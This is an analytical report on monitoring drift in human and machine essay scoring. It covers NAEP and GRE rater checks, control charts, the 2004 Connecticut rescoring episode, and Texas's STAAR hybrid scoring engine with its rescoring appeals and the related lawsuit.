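A calibration set is a batch of answers that raters score to refresh their training. *Calibration of Scoring Raters* (2007), from the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), describes the routine for the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal survey the center runs to measure what American pupils know. A supervisor picks five to ten answers, and everyone on the team scores the same ones. Teams generally do this at the start of a shift and after any break longer than fifteen minutes.

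For a new question, the supervisor draws the set from a pool of 300 answers, picking ones the supervisor thinks already have the right scores. The exercise therefore pulls raters towards the supervisor's current reading of the rubric, even if that reading has drifted. For a question carried over from an earlier assessment, the set consists of old answers with their old scores, which holds the team to the earlier standard.

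GRE raters must pass a calibration test on benchmark essays before they start live scoring. In *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019) investigated whether raters need to calibrate every day. Each of 46 experienced raters scored up to 630 essays on one of two types of question. The effect of calibrating on the first day lasted through at least three scoring days, and the researchers concluded that calibrating less often was unlikely to make scoring less accurate. Accuracy may also depend on the type of question. The study included no novices, and its mix of scores did not necessarily match that of live scoring. Three days is also short compared with the months or years over which a scoring standard can shift.

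Raters know when they are taking a calibration set and may score it more carefully. Seeding avoids this problem by mixing pre-scored answers into the live queue, where raters cannot tell them from the other answers. Agencies use the results to decide whether to retrain a rater, rescore their work or dismiss them, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) from the Center for Assessment, a nonprofit that advises American states on testing.

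Seeded answers reveal a shift shared by a group of raters faster than a shift in one rater. If one answer in twenty is seeded, a rater who marks 100 essays a day scores five seeded ones. With rater errors of 0.6 points, as in the GRE example, the average of five errors has a standard error of 0.27, which is too large to show in one day that the rater has become a quarter of a point too harsh. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes 36 seeded answers, or more than seven days' work. A team of 50 such raters scores 250 seeded answers in a day, which reduces the standard error to 0.04 and would make a shared shift of a quarter of a point obvious. This works only if the experts who set the scores for the seeded answers have not shifted in the same direction.

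In back-reading, a supervisor reviews answers that raters have already scored. NCES's *Backreading* sets a target of at least 5% of each day's work. Because the answers come from the live test, the supervisor may find mistakes on kinds of answer that no calibration set contains. But the supervisor also sees the rater's score, and may be swayed by it. Back-reading is suited to finding a rater whose scoring has drifted from the team's, but is much less effective at detecting drift that the supervisor and the whole team share.

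### Rescoring old answers

In trend scoring, the agency keeps a pool of answers from an earlier assessment, gives them to current raters and compares the new scores with the old ones. NCES's *NAEP Scoring* calls the result cross-year agreement. Since the answers are identical, a change in their average score must come from the raters or the instructions they follow.

After revising the GRE in 2011, ETS mixed 1,308 papers from that autumn into live scoring in March 2012 and again in August. The average score was 3.53 the first time and 3.56 the second, and the two distributions were nearly identical. The raters' standard evidently held steady over those five months. Robin and Kim compare the two rescorings with each other, so the result doesn't show whether either matched the papers' original scores.

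The obvious way to analyse trend scores, comparing the sample's pass rates before and after rescoring, can produce a false alarm. Suppose raters mark answers pass or fail, 80% of answers deserve a pass, and every rater in both years is wrong 10% of the time at random, so nobody has drifted. In the first year, 26% of answers fail. The agency picks 100 fails and 100 passes for rescoring so that it has enough fails to examine. Many of the fails were good answers that a first-year rater misjudged, so the second-year raters pass 35 of them, while failing only 12 of the passes. The sample's pass rate rises from 50% to 61%, which makes the second-year raters look more lenient.

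Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, simulated the use of rescoring to detect rater drift under 78,750 combinations of conditions. The usual paired test controlled false alarms only when the sample had the same mix of scores as the original year. Agencies often have good reason to choose a different mix. NAEP, for example, does so to have enough answers at the rarer scores.

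The remedy is to treat each original score separately. In the example, the agency would look up the second scores that other raters gave in the first year to answers that had failed. About 35% would have passed then too, so if 35% pass when rescored now, that is no sign of drift. In the simulations, this approach produced false alarms about 2% of the time or less on average, however the agency chose its sample. It requires second scores from the original year, which NAEP has. According to NCES's *Reading Interrater Agreement*, a second person scores a random 5% of reading answers in the largest samples and 25% in smaller ones. Donoghue and Sgammato add that the same problem arises when comparing an engine with people, or a new version of an engine with the old one.

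An agency that finds drift can retrain its raters or adjust the new scores by the difference between the two years' raters. The adjustment makes scores from the two years comparable, but it doesn't establish which year's raters were right.

### Control charts

A control chart is a graph of one statistic over time, with lines that show how far it normally varies. Factories used these charts long before testing agencies did. *What are Control Charts?*, from the statistics handbook of NIST, the American standards institute, describes where the lines go. The centre line is the statistic's average while the process is working properly, and the upper and lower limits usually lie three standard deviations from it. If the statistic follows a normal distribution and nothing is wrong, a point falls outside the limits with probability 0.0027, or about once in 370 points.

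Points inside the control limits can also indicate a problem if they form a pattern. Schafer, Coverdale and colleagues (2011), in *Quality Control Charts in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*, list several common rules for detecting such patterns, including one that raises an alarm when seven points in a row are on the same side of the centre line.

Suppose an agency wants to chart the daily difference between the average machine score and the average human score,

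$$d_t = \bar{M}_t - \bar{H}_t .$$

With the illustrative errors from the GRE example, the difference on a single essay has a standard deviation of 0.72 points. If a person and the engine both score 400 essays a day, $d_t$ has a standard deviation of $0.72/\sqrt{400} = 0.036$. Suppose the centre line is 0.02, the average from a period when trend scoring found no drift. The limits are then $0.02 \pm 3 \times 0.036$, or −0.088 and 0.128.

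| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine minus human | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

Day 10 is above the upper limit, but the rule about runs has already raised an alarm on day 9, because days 3 to 9 are all above the centre line. Every day up to then is within the limits. This is typical of a small, lasting shift. If the true gap grows by 0.05 points, any one day has only about a 5% chance of crossing a limit, but there is a 55% chance that the next seven days will all be above the centre line. The drawback of the rule is more false alarms, since a run of seven turns up about once in 127 days even when nothing is wrong.

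The alarm doesn't identify the cause. The raters may have become harsher, the essays may have changed, or the mix of test takers may be different. The mix matters because e-rater overrated issue essays from mainland China by 0.45 points. If the share of such essays rose by 30 percentage points on one day, $d_t$ would rise by 0.135 and cross the limit without any change in scoring. Separate charts for large groups would help, as would limits based on the statistic's past day-to-day variation, which will usually be larger than the formula above implies.

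*Monitoring of Scoring Using the e-rater Automated Scoring System and Human Raters* (Wang and von Davier, 2014) argued for a standard way to monitor the severity of human and automated scoring over time and across testing programs. *Monitoring the performance of human and automated scores for spoken responses* (Wang, Zechner and Sun, 2018) extended the use of charts to speaking tests.

Maryland used control charts for a state test that consisted entirely of written answers. Each year its contractor had current raters rescore a sample of the previous year's papers, and used the results to adjust for differences between the two years' raters. From 2001, researchers at the University of Maryland charted these differences and many other statistics for 18 combinations of grade and subject, and reported only the unusual ones to the state's technical advisers. The work cost less than $20,000. One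 alarm occurred because the share of third-grade pupils with the lowest possible writing score had fallen to 11%, compared with a historical average of about 23%. The advisers attributed this to better education. More lenient scoring could produce the same change on that chart, so the rescored papers were important for telling the two explanations apart.

### The engine as a fixed yardstick

A scoring engine can also be used to check raters for drift, because its standard stays the same as long as nobody refits it, while theirs may change. In a chapter of Wendler and Bridgeman's collection, Trapani, Bridgeman and Breyer tried this on about 356,000 GRE essays from October 2008 to June 2009. They compared the results with those from the 2006–2007 essays ETS had used to prepare the engine for the GRE.

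| | 2006–2007 | 2008–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Issue essays: exact agreement | 59% | 57% |
| Issue essays: correlation | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Issue essays: standardized mean difference | −0.02 | 0.22 |
| Argument essays: exact agreement | 53% | 52% |
| Argument essays: correlation | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Argument essays: standardized mean difference | −0.01 | 0.21 |

Exact agreement slipped by only one or two percentage points, which nobody would have worried about. Meanwhile the average machine score had moved more than a fifth of a standard deviation above the average human score. (The chapter lists the change as 0.20 for both types of essay, although its own figures imply 0.24 and 0.22.)

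The researchers say the gap will stay the same only if three things hold steady: the test takers' ability, the nature of their writing and the raters' standards. They found that ability varied by season, with stronger candidates in the autumn, but saw little or no change overall. The writing had changed somewhat, for unclear reasons. Issue essays differed from the earlier ones in number of words, mechanics and average word length, and argument essays in usage and average word length, each by more than 0.10 standard deviations.

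To test the raters, ETS had current raters rescore 3,000 of the 2006–2007 essays in 2009 without knowing the earlier scores. The new scores were about 0.23 lower on average. Changes in students' writing cannot explain this, because the essays were the same. Trapani and colleagues concluded that human scoring had become more severe, and that tracking the gap between human and engine scores is a useful first step in monitoring raters.

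The evidence for greater severity is strong, but it is less certain that severity accounts for the whole gap. The 0.23 is close to the size of that gap, but it is unclear from the chapter whether the figure is in points or standard deviations, and changes in the writing could have raised or lowered the machine scores at the same time. A change in who took the test is an unlikely explanation, because with a gap of 0.68 standard deviations for issue essays from mainland China, the share of test takers from there would have had to rise by about 32 percentage points to move the overall average by 0.22.

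The GRE's check-score rule limits the harm from a faulty engine, but not the harm from drift among the human raters. If the raters have become stricter, the second readers are stricter too, and the lower scores become the scores of record.

### Connecticut, 2004

Connecticut tested pupils in grades 4, 6 and 8 in reading, writing and mathematics every autumn. CTB/McGraw-Hill replaced the state's long-standing contractor, Harcourt Assessment, and had its first full year in 2003. People scored the written answers. *Connecticut Tests Delayed By Scoring Glitches* (Archer, 2004) reported that state officials noticed these scores were substantially lower than in the company's pilot a year earlier. The company agreed to rescore the written answers of about 120,000 pupils.

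The second set of scores was also low, and the state asked for a third scoring of parts of the test. In the first results, the share of pupils who met state goals was up to 20 percentage points below expectations, according to Lytwyn's local newspaper report, *Connecticut Mastery Test Results Face Another Delay*. The multiple-choice questions had no apparent problems. A company spokesman said that the scores were accurate and that the scoring had followed procedures the state had approved. He said the mismatch with the previous year, when Harcourt did the scoring, might come from the change of company.

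Officials could compare the scores with the company's own pilot and with the previous year's results. Both comparisons involved different pupils' answers, so neither could distinguish stricter scoring from weaker writing. The multiple-choice results suggest stricter scoring, because a real collapse in attainment would probably have lowered those results too.

News reports do not establish which checks the company ran. If the raters were all equally too strict from the first day, some checks would have revealed much more than others.

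| Method | Likely result in Connecticut |
|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | Normal, since all the raters were equally strict |
| Calibration sets and seeded answers | Normal if the company's current experts had set the scores; an alarm if the scores came from the pilot or from Harcourt |
| Back-reading | Normal, unless supervisors held to the older standard |
| Trend scoring | Lower scores on identical answers, which would identify the raters as the cause |
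| Daily control chart | A steady line, because there was no change during the season |
| Yearly control chart of results | An alarm, with no indication of the cause |
| Engine fitted to earlier human scores | A gap between machine and human averages from the first day |

Trend scoring would also have taken little work. The company could have rescored 500 old answers before it scored anything else. With rater errors of 0.6 points in both years, that would have measured the average shift with a standard error of about 0.04 points. The company could have rescored pilot answers to test whether its raters had changed since the pilot, and Harcourt's answers to test the spokesman's explanation.

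*Local Mastery Test Scores Show A Positive Trend* (Lytwyn) reports that one district received its pupils' results on 25 June, though they are normally due in January. A later notice from the State of Connecticut implies that the final scores were higher than the previous year's. This suggests, but does not prove, that the first scoring was too harsh. If an agency orders a rescoring when results look too low and stops when they look plausible, a match with the previous year is no longer independent evidence. *Connecticut Hires New Test Company* (Archer, 2005) reported that the state and the company ended their contract by mutual agreement. The company said that the next autumn's tests had needed no rescoring.

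### What has to stay fixed

For trend scoring, an agency has to keep the old answers, their original scores and the rubric. If it rewrites the rubric, any change in the scores of old answers combines the effect of the new wording with any drift. Raters must also be unable to tell old answers from live ones, so in practice the old questions must still be in use.

An engine used to detect drift in human raters must keep the same weights and the same software for measuring features. Refitting the engine to current human scores, as described in the Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study*, makes it follow the raters and can remove the disagreement that would have revealed their drift. Changing the version of a language-model judge similarly removes the fixed standard for comparison. The Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* cites simulations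 in which even improvements to an engine could make results less comparable over time, and calls for research on real tests.

An unchanged engine gives a stored answer the same score every time, so an agency cannot use stored answers to check whether the engine scores new writing well. For that check, the agency needs new answers that humans have scored. Those human scores are a sound standard only if the raters have first rescored stored answers and shown that they still score as they used to.

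## Texas: sending uncertain answers to human scorers

Unlike on the GRE, most answers to Texas's state reading tests are never read by a person. The state therefore has to choose which answers to send to human scorers without having a human score to compare with the machine's.

Texas combined machine and human scoring to handle the volume of essays created by a redesign of its state tests, known as STAAR (the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness). The redesign put an essay in the reading and language arts test at every grade level. Officials estimated that scoring the new tests entirely by hand would take four to five times as many people and cost an extra $15–20 million a year, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. The state first used the combined scoring in December 2023, according to the Texas Education Agency's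 *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses*. People score everything on the Spanish-language tests.

The Texas Education Agency's technical report on the spring 2024 tests gives detailed results. Of the 9,690,388 written answers, 28.2% got their score of record from people and 71.8% from the engine. (One passage gives the engine's share as 72.2%, a slip.)

### An essay's route through the system

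Each test had three written questions. A one-point question asked pupils to rewrite one or more sentences for clarity and correctness, and a two-point question asked about a reading passage. The third was an essay, which readers score from 0 to 3 for ideas and from 0 to 2 for language conventions. The essay's score of record is the sum of two readers' scores, so an essay can earn up to 6 points for ideas and 4 for conventions.

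When a seventh-grader submits an essay, the system first applies fixed rules. The essay gets a condition code and a score of zero, without anyone reading it, if it is blank, consists of a refusal such as "I don't know", is mainly in Spanish, has eight words or fewer, repeats the same text over and over, or copies 80% of its text from the passage or the question. The system then picks about a tenth of the remaining essays at random for people to score.

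The contractor, Cambium Assessment, fits two models for ideas and two for conventions. In each pair, one model predicts the first human reader's score and the other predicts the second reader's. Each gives a probability for every score on the rubric, and the engine combines them into a probability for every total:

$$P(\text{total}=s)=\sum_k P_1(k)\,P_2(s-k).$$

The most likely total becomes the machine score. If both models give a 90% probability to a score of 2 for ideas, a total of 4 has a probability of at least 81%. If both give 50% to a 1 and 50% to a 2, the most likely total is 3, with a probability of 50%.

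The second of these essays is the kind that low-confidence routing should catch. Cambium's confidence model is a probit regression that estimates the chance of a match with the final human score:

$$P(\text{match})=\Phi(b_0+b_1x_1+b_2x_2+\dots),$$

where the $x$'s describe the pattern of the scoring models' outputs, the $b$'s are fitted weights and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function used in the GRE example. Answers with low confidence often lie on the border between two scores, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023).

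Each essay has one confidence value for ideas and one for conventions. Cambium standardizes both to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then adds them. Essays whose combined value falls below the tenth percentile go to human scorers. An essay with −1.5 for conventions and +1.5 for ideas therefore counts as average and keeps its machine score, although its conventions score is doubtful.

Texas also sends an essay to an expert if the paired models' scores differ by more than a point, or if the essay is very short but scores above the minimum. Both cases get the code "unusual scores". Answers also go to an expert if too much of their wording was absent from the engine's fitting data ("out of vocabulary"), or if a statistical model predicts that a person would give them a condition code ("nonspecific").

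The people who score these answers do not see the machine score. Two of them read every essay, and an expert resolves wide disagreements on ideas or conventions. One person reads each short answer, a second also reads a quarter of them, and an expert settles any difference between the two. The human result becomes the score of record, however far it is from the machine's, and a disagreement with the machine does not bring in another reader as it would on the GRE.

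A few days after the tests closed, Cambium refitted the engine to answers that people had scored that season, then used it to rescore everything. The original essay models came from field tests in 2022, and the agency wanted the final scores to reflect how pupils now wrote and how raters now scored. Any answer that the refitted engine flagged as uncertain also went to people. Answers that people had already read kept their human scores.

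These are the shares of all answers that went to people, by the reason the agency recorded.

| Reason | Short answers | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit sample | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| Condition code | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| Low confidence | 16.3% | 16.5% |
| All reasons | 27.8% | 29.2% |

Low confidence accounts for more than a tenth of answers because either the original or the refitted engine could send an answer to a person. For the seventh-grade essay, the figure was 24.3%. Two 10% cut-offs could together flag at most 20% of essays, so at least one must have flagged more than 10%.

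### Agreement on short answers

In the random sample, every question met the agency's criteria. These included the usual limits on QWK and SMD. For short answers, the engine's rate of exact agreement with human scorers also had to be no more than 5.25 percentage points below the rate between two human scorers.

| Exact agreement | Random sample: two humans | Random sample: engine and human | Low confidence: two humans | Low confidence: engine and human |
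|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, 1 point | 93.9% | 95.7% | 88.5% | 84.7% |
| Reading, 2 points | 75.8% | 78.5% | 69.4% | 60.4% |
| All short answers | 84.8% | 87.1% | 78.9% | 72.5% |

The engine's lead of 2.3 points in the random sample is partly due to a difference in how the engine and the human readers were measured. The human figure compares one reader's scores with another's, whereas the engine's figure compares its scores with the final scores, which include an expert's corrections. About 22% of the short answers in the sample had a second reading, and the two readers differed on roughly 15% of those. If the expert overruled the first reader in half of those disagreements, the corrections changed about 1.7% of the final scores. If the engine agreed with the expert each time, the corrections would account for most of its lead.

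The random sample also includes the answers that Cambium used for refitting. These made up 28.8% of the short answers in the sample, and half of the sampled answers to one ninth-grade question, so the agreement figures are probably somewhat too high. The agency could check this by recalculating the figures without those answers.

The low-confidence columns show that the routing finds answers that are hard for the machine to score. The machine's agreement with people fell by 14.6 points, and its QWK fell from 0.86 to 0.61. People found these answers harder too. Agreement between two readers fell by 5.9 points, and their QWK fell from 0.82 to 0.69.

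### How many mismatches the cut-off finds

The agency does not report what share of the engine's mismatches with human scorers low-confidence routing finds, but its figures allow an estimate. The random sample shows how often the engine and a person differ on each question. If the same rate holds outside the sample, multiplying it by the number of answers there gives the total mismatches. The low-confidence results show how many of these went to people, and dividing that number by the total gives the share.

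| Question type | Answers sent for low confidence | Share of all mismatches among them | Mismatch rate in the answers left to the engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, 1 point | 18% | 62% | 2% |
| Reading, 2 points | 20% | 37% | 17% |

Sending the same number of answers to human scorers at random would find 18% and 20% of the mismatches. The actual cut-off finds far more on rewriting questions, where an answer is right or wrong and the engine can usually identify the close cases. On reading questions, it misses most mismatches, and about 380,000 answers kept a machine score that a human scorer would probably have changed.

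Many of these mismatches would also have occurred between two human scorers, who differ on 24% of reading answers, so they are not all engine errors. But the engine's high confidence in a reading score is weak evidence that a person would give the same score.

A percentile cut-off also fixes the amount of human work for each question, regardless of how much the question needs. On the ninth-grade rewriting question, people read 75,321 low-confidence answers, and the engine matched their scores 95.1% of the time, slightly more often than two people matched each other. On the tenth-grade essay, people read 54,817 low-confidence answers, and the engine matched their conventions score only 27.4% of the time. Setting the cut-off at a fixed estimated chance that the engine matches a human score would move readers from the first question to the second.

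### Essays

For essays, exact agreement was lower, as one would expect on longer scales.

| Engine compared with final human score | Random sample | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas (0–6): exact agreement | 54% | 38% |
| Ideas: two or more points apart | 10% | 18% |
| Ideas: range of QWK across grades | 0.86–0.92 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Conventions (0–4): exact agreement | 58% | 38% |
| Conventions: two or more points apart | 9% | 17% |
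| Conventions: range of QWK across grades | 0.81–0.88 | 0.38–0.67 |

The agency had no human benchmark for these summed scores, because only one pair of people reads each essay. It therefore applied the fixed QWK limit of 0.70, which is a low bar for a sum. A better benchmark is how well the sum from one pair of readers would agree with the sum from another pair. If $r$ is the correlation between two single readers, the Spearman–Brown formula puts the correlation between the two sums at

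$$\frac{2r}{1+r}.$$

In fourth grade, two individual readers had a QWK of 0.67 on conventions. Treating this as a correlation gives a benchmark of $1.34/1.67=0.80$, and the engine reached 0.82. On the other fifteen essay scores, the engine was above the benchmark calculated this way or within about 0.01 of it. The estimate is rough because experts had settled the widest disagreements, but the engine's essay scores meet a stricter standard than the agency's.

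On low-confidence essays, the engine fell short of this benchmark in several grades. For ideas in sixth grade, it reached 0.62, compared with about 0.78 expected from another pair of readers. But in third, seventh and eighth grade, it did about as well as another pair would have.

The low-confidence essays were almost as hard for people to score as for the machine. On the original rubric scales, exact agreement between two readers fell from 67% in the random sample to 55% on these essays. Agreement between the first model and the first reader fell from 66% to 52%, and between the second model and the second reader from 71% to 55%. QWK also fell steeply, partly because these essays contain fewer zeros and top scores, which lowers QWK by itself. Sending such an essay to people replaces an uncertain machine score with the sum of two uncertain human scores. That is an improvement in some grades,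 but another pair of readers might well have given a different total.

The agency also compared the final scores, whether from a machine or a person, with the human scores in the random sample. The averages were close. The largest gap on essays was in tenth grade, where the final scores averaged 5.22 out of 10 and the human scores averaged 5.02.

### Results for groups of pupils

The agency repeated its checks for girls and boys, for Black, Latino and White pupils, for economically disadvantaged pupils, and for emergent bilingual pupils, who are still learning English. The samples were large, with several thousand emergent bilingual pupils for every question.

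Only the tenth-grade reading question failed in any group. The engine's exact agreement with human scorers was 5.5 points below the agreement between human scorers for boys and 5.8 points below for emergent bilingual pupils, just past the limit of 5.25. The gap for all pupils was 4.6 points, so the engine was relatively weak on this question overall.

No group's average machine score differed from its average human score by more than 0.15 standard deviations. Some programs use a limit of 0.10 for groups. The third-grade reading question would have failed that limit for every group, because the engine scored it 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations too high. This is a scoring fault, but it gave no group much advantage over another. The results show no gap like the one ETS found for GRE issue essays from mainland China.

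However, the comparison covers only pupils whose answers were in the random sample, and the agency does not report how often each group's answers went to human scorers or received an automatic zero.

### Zeros that nobody read

The fixed rules gave a zero to about 10% of all essays, or some 320,000. The share was highest in third grade, where 9.6% of essays had too few words and 5.4% were mostly copied text.

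Most of these zeros are probably right. Eight words are too few for an essay, and human readers also gave zero for ideas to 27% of the third-grade essays in the random sample. The rule on copying is more debatable. Human readers have a code for an essay that "lacks any original writing", but the machine's rule applies to an essay that is 80% copied, so a 200-word essay with 40 words of the pupil's own could still get an automatic zero.

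The random audit cannot settle the matter, because it seems to leave out the essays that get an automatic zero. If 10% of essays get such a zero and the system samples a tenth of the rest, the sample should contain 9.0% of all essays, which is the figure the agency reports. The third-grade figures fit this pattern too.

The sizes of the random samples also suggest that some groups of pupils received automatic zeros more often than others. In ninth grade, the essay sample has 14% fewer economically disadvantaged pupils than the reading-question sample, but only 6% fewer other pupils. In third grade, the figures are 17% and 9%. Emergent bilingual pupils show a similar difference in ninth grade (20% against 8% for others) but not in third grade. Automatic zeros are the most likely reason for most of the missing essays. These pupils may simply have submitted more very short or copied essays,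 but the agency's fairness results cannot show whether human scorers would also have given those essays zeros.

The agency could check the automatic zeros by having people read 500 randomly chosen third-grade essays that received them. If none earned a point, the agency could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of such essays deserved one. This would add little work, since people read more than 940,000 essays that season for other reasons.

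The public explanation of the system was also misleading on this point. In its December 2023 account of the scoring process, the agency said that answers with condition codes went to people, and it listed codes for blank, very short and copied answers. *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions & Facts*, a guide from ESC Region 13, one of the state's regional support centres for schools, repeated this. But in spring 2024, only three of the nine codes sent an answer to a person.

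### Codes that did bring in a person

The engine marked about 65,000 answers as out of vocabulary, and experts read them all. They gave a zero to between 97% and 100% of these answers, depending on the question. The review changed very few scores, and the agency is considering dropping it. There is good evidence for dropping it, but only because people read the answers. Reviewing a small random sample would preserve the check with little effort, in case pupils start using new words that aren't in the engine's vocabulary.

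The code for unusual scores was much more useful. It covered about 30,000 essays, and the experts' scores ranged across the whole scale. In tenth grade, 38% of these essays got zero for conventions and 22% got full marks, so an agency could not replace the experts' review by giving every such essay the same score.

Many other human readings resulted from a version of the engine that the agency then replaced. About 222,000 answers went to human scorers because that version gave them condition codes, but the refitted engine gave such codes to only about 95,000. The agency is considering using only the refitted engine to choose answers for human scoring, which would avoid this waste but delay most human reading until after the refit.

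### Refitting on the easier answers

Refitting the engine depends on getting human scores quickly, but in 2024 they came in slowly. When Cambium refitted the engine, it had human scores for only 17.4% of the essays in the random sample. For the tenth-grade essay, it had 2,515 scores, or 6.1%.

The early answers were unusual in that, according to the Texas Education Agency, two human readers had agreed on most of them. This is probably because scores arrive sooner when no expert has to settle a disagreement. The essay figures support this. In the part of the early batch that Cambium held back for testing, exact agreement between two readers was only about two points higher than in the full random sample, but their average QWK was 0.81 instead of 0.74. QWK penalises large disagreements most, so the early batch seems to have lacked the essays that needed an expert.

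Such a batch contains few of the hardest essays, so the engine gets little training on them, and testing it on the held-back part of the batch overstates its accuracy. The agency recognised that the batch inflated human agreement, and used the full random sample for the human comparison on short answers. Scoring results on the full sample were still good, so the batch probably did only limited harm to the engine.

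The confidence model may have been affected more. Cambium fitted it to the held-back answers and used the same answers to set the cutoff at the tenth percentile. If those answers were easier to score than the rest, more than a tenth of the live answers would fall below the cutoff, which may be why the seventh-grade figure reached 24.3%. The tenth-grade essay had only 376 held-back responses, so a cutoff meant to flag 10% of similar essays could easily flag from 7% to 13%.

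The agency wants human scores sooner so that it can refit the engine earlier in the testing period. To remove the selection bias, Cambium would also need to wait until every answer in a random batch has its final score, including those sent to an expert, before using any of the batch.

### Changes since 2024

The Texas Education Agency's *Technical Digest* page lists separate studies of automated scoring for spring 2023 and spring 2024, but none for later years. The basic design has continued. The agency's *Grade 5 Reading Language Arts Constructed-Response Scoring Guide* (2025) still describes an essay score of up to 10 points from two scorers. Menchaca (2026) reported in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* that the engine still did most of the initial grading in 2026, when rescoring requests tripled.

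Texas also selects some essays for human rescoring based on what is at stake for the pupil. The Texas Education Agency now rescores the essay of any pupil whose total is one point short of the next performance level. A state law, House Bill 8, requires automatic rescoring by hand for certain reading tests from the 2027–28 school year, according to the agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. The agency began early, with the December 2025 tests.

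This rule puts human effort where a single point matters most, and it can catch a confident machine score that is wrong. But it can only move pupils up a level, because it automatically rescores those one point below the line and not those who have just reached it. Even if the first scores were right on average, the rule would therefore raise the share of pupils who reach each level.

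## Texas: what human rescoring on appeal found

A Texas school district or parent who doubts the score of a written answer can ask for a person to rescore it. Such requests were rare before the state began scoring by machine. They are now the main public evidence against the automated scoring engine, although they are a poor sample for judging it.

### Zeros on the essays

The dispute began over zeros on the written part of the state test. Texas Public Radio (2024) reported that about 5% of Houston fourth-graders got a zero in 2021, and about 54% did in 2023. People scored all the spring 2023 answers, according to ESC Region 13, so the scoring engine can't have caused that increase. Between those years, the state redesigned the test and moved it fully online, and the pandemic set pupils back.

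Zeros rose sharply again in December 2023, in the first round that the engine scored. Menchaca reported in the Texas Tribune that, according to the Texas Education Agency, many of those pupils were retaking the exam. Pupils who retake an exam are weaker on average than those who take it in spring, so their results would include more zeros under any method of scoring. The agency also let district officials look at the essays that received zeros, but in a letter it ruled out any discussion of the scoring or the rubric at these viewings. The viewings were therefore unlikely to persuade superintendents who doubted the scores.

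NBC DFW's *Superintendents question automated grading system* reports that 45% to 50% of Dallas pupils, depending on grade level, got zeros in spring 2024. This time the agency cited the rubric. Any attempt at an answer used to earn more than zero, but under the new rubric an off-topic essay gets a zero even if its grammar is perfect. This change fits the jump between 2021 and 2023 well, but it is a weaker explanation for a further rise in 2024, because the redesigned test, presumably with its new rubric, was already in use in spring 2023.

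Zero rates can differ between years because the scoring, the test or the pupils changed. Comparing machine and human scores for the same answers avoids this problem and gives much better evidence. When the agency ran the human-scored answers from spring 2023 through the engine, the engine agreed with human scorers at least as often as they agreed with each other. Average machine and human scores were also close in the random sample from spring 2024. This evidence favours the agency, except on the zeros that fixed rules gave to essays nobody read.

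### The districts' lawsuit

In August 2024, five school districts sued Mike Morath, the state's education commissioner, to stop him from publishing the A–F ratings that Texas gives its schools and districts based partly on test results. Another 28 districts joined shortly before the hearing, and a trial court blocked the ratings in September. Machine scoring was one of the districts' four grounds. On 3 July 2025 the state's Fifteenth Court of Appeals, in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), lifted the injunction and dismissed the claims.

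The districts relied on administrators who had found some results hard to explain, such as a drop of eight percentage points in fifth-grade science scores. The agency's director of assessment answered that these pupils had been in first grade when schools closed in spring 2020. The commissioner also called members of the state's advisory committee of testing experts. One of them, Andrew Ho of Harvard, testified that the engine did better than another human reader would have, and that the evidence pointed to a real decline in achievement. The districts called no testing expert. The court held that the reliability of automated scoring is a matter for experts, so the administrators' doubts were not evidence against it.

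The administrators had also testified that human rescoring raised many of the scores they challenged. The court replied that written answers don't have precise scores. A rescoring shows whether the engine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which was right.

The court's point is sound for a single answer, because two human readers often differ as well and one changed score proves little. It is less persuasive for thousands of answers, because the engine is meant to match human scores. If human readers consistently gave higher scores than the engine on a fair sample, which the districts did not have, the engine would be failing at its purpose even if nobody could name the right score for any one essay.

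The court also did not find that the engine was accurate. To overcome the commissioner's immunity from suit, the districts had to show that he had acted outside the law. State law does not specify whether people or machines should score the tests, but it requires independent experts to find the tests valid and reliable, and the advisory committee had done so. The districts had asked for data on rescoring requests and essay scores, broken down by school and by group of pupils. The majority thought the request far too broad, though one judge, dissenting in part, would have allowed some further collection of evidence. The ruling therefore left the districts' suspicion largely untested.

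### The growth in requests

The state received 2,758 requests to rescore written answers on the spring 2024 reading tests, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, told Menchaca that superintendents had heard about the process from one another and from the news. Wider awareness of the process would raise the number of requests even if scoring had not changed.

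| Requests | Number | Share raised |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2024 | over 4,600 answers | about 43% |
| Dallas, 2025 | 5,420 tests | 35% |
| Alpine, 2025 | 79 tests | about 37% |
| Arlington, 2025 | 4,370 requests | 25% in grades 3–8, 16% in high school |
| All of Texas, 2025 | about 21,600 tests | 28% by late July |
| All of Texas, 2026 | 64,489 requests | about 21% |

The Arlington figures come from the Star-Telegram's *AI scoring errors on STAAR exams lead Arlington ISD to appeal* (2025), and those for Dallas, Alpine and the state in 2025 come from the Longview News-Journal. Dallas's total for 2024 is larger than the whole state's, perhaps because one request can cover several answers. The 2026 share is calculated as if all of the roughly 13,300 raised scores came from requests rather than from the automatic rescoring of essays near a performance level.

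As the requests tripled, the share that succeeded fell from 28% to 21%. One would expect this if districts sent the most promising answers first and less promising ones later.

State officials stress how few scores changed. *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (San Angelo LIVE!, 2026), a reprint of the Tribune's story, reports that more than 3.2 million pupils took the reading tests in spring 2026 and that scores changed on fewer than 0.5% of the written answers. But rescoring requests covered only about 2% of the tests, so we can infer almost nothing from that figure about the other 98%, where many machine scores probably differ from the ones people would give.

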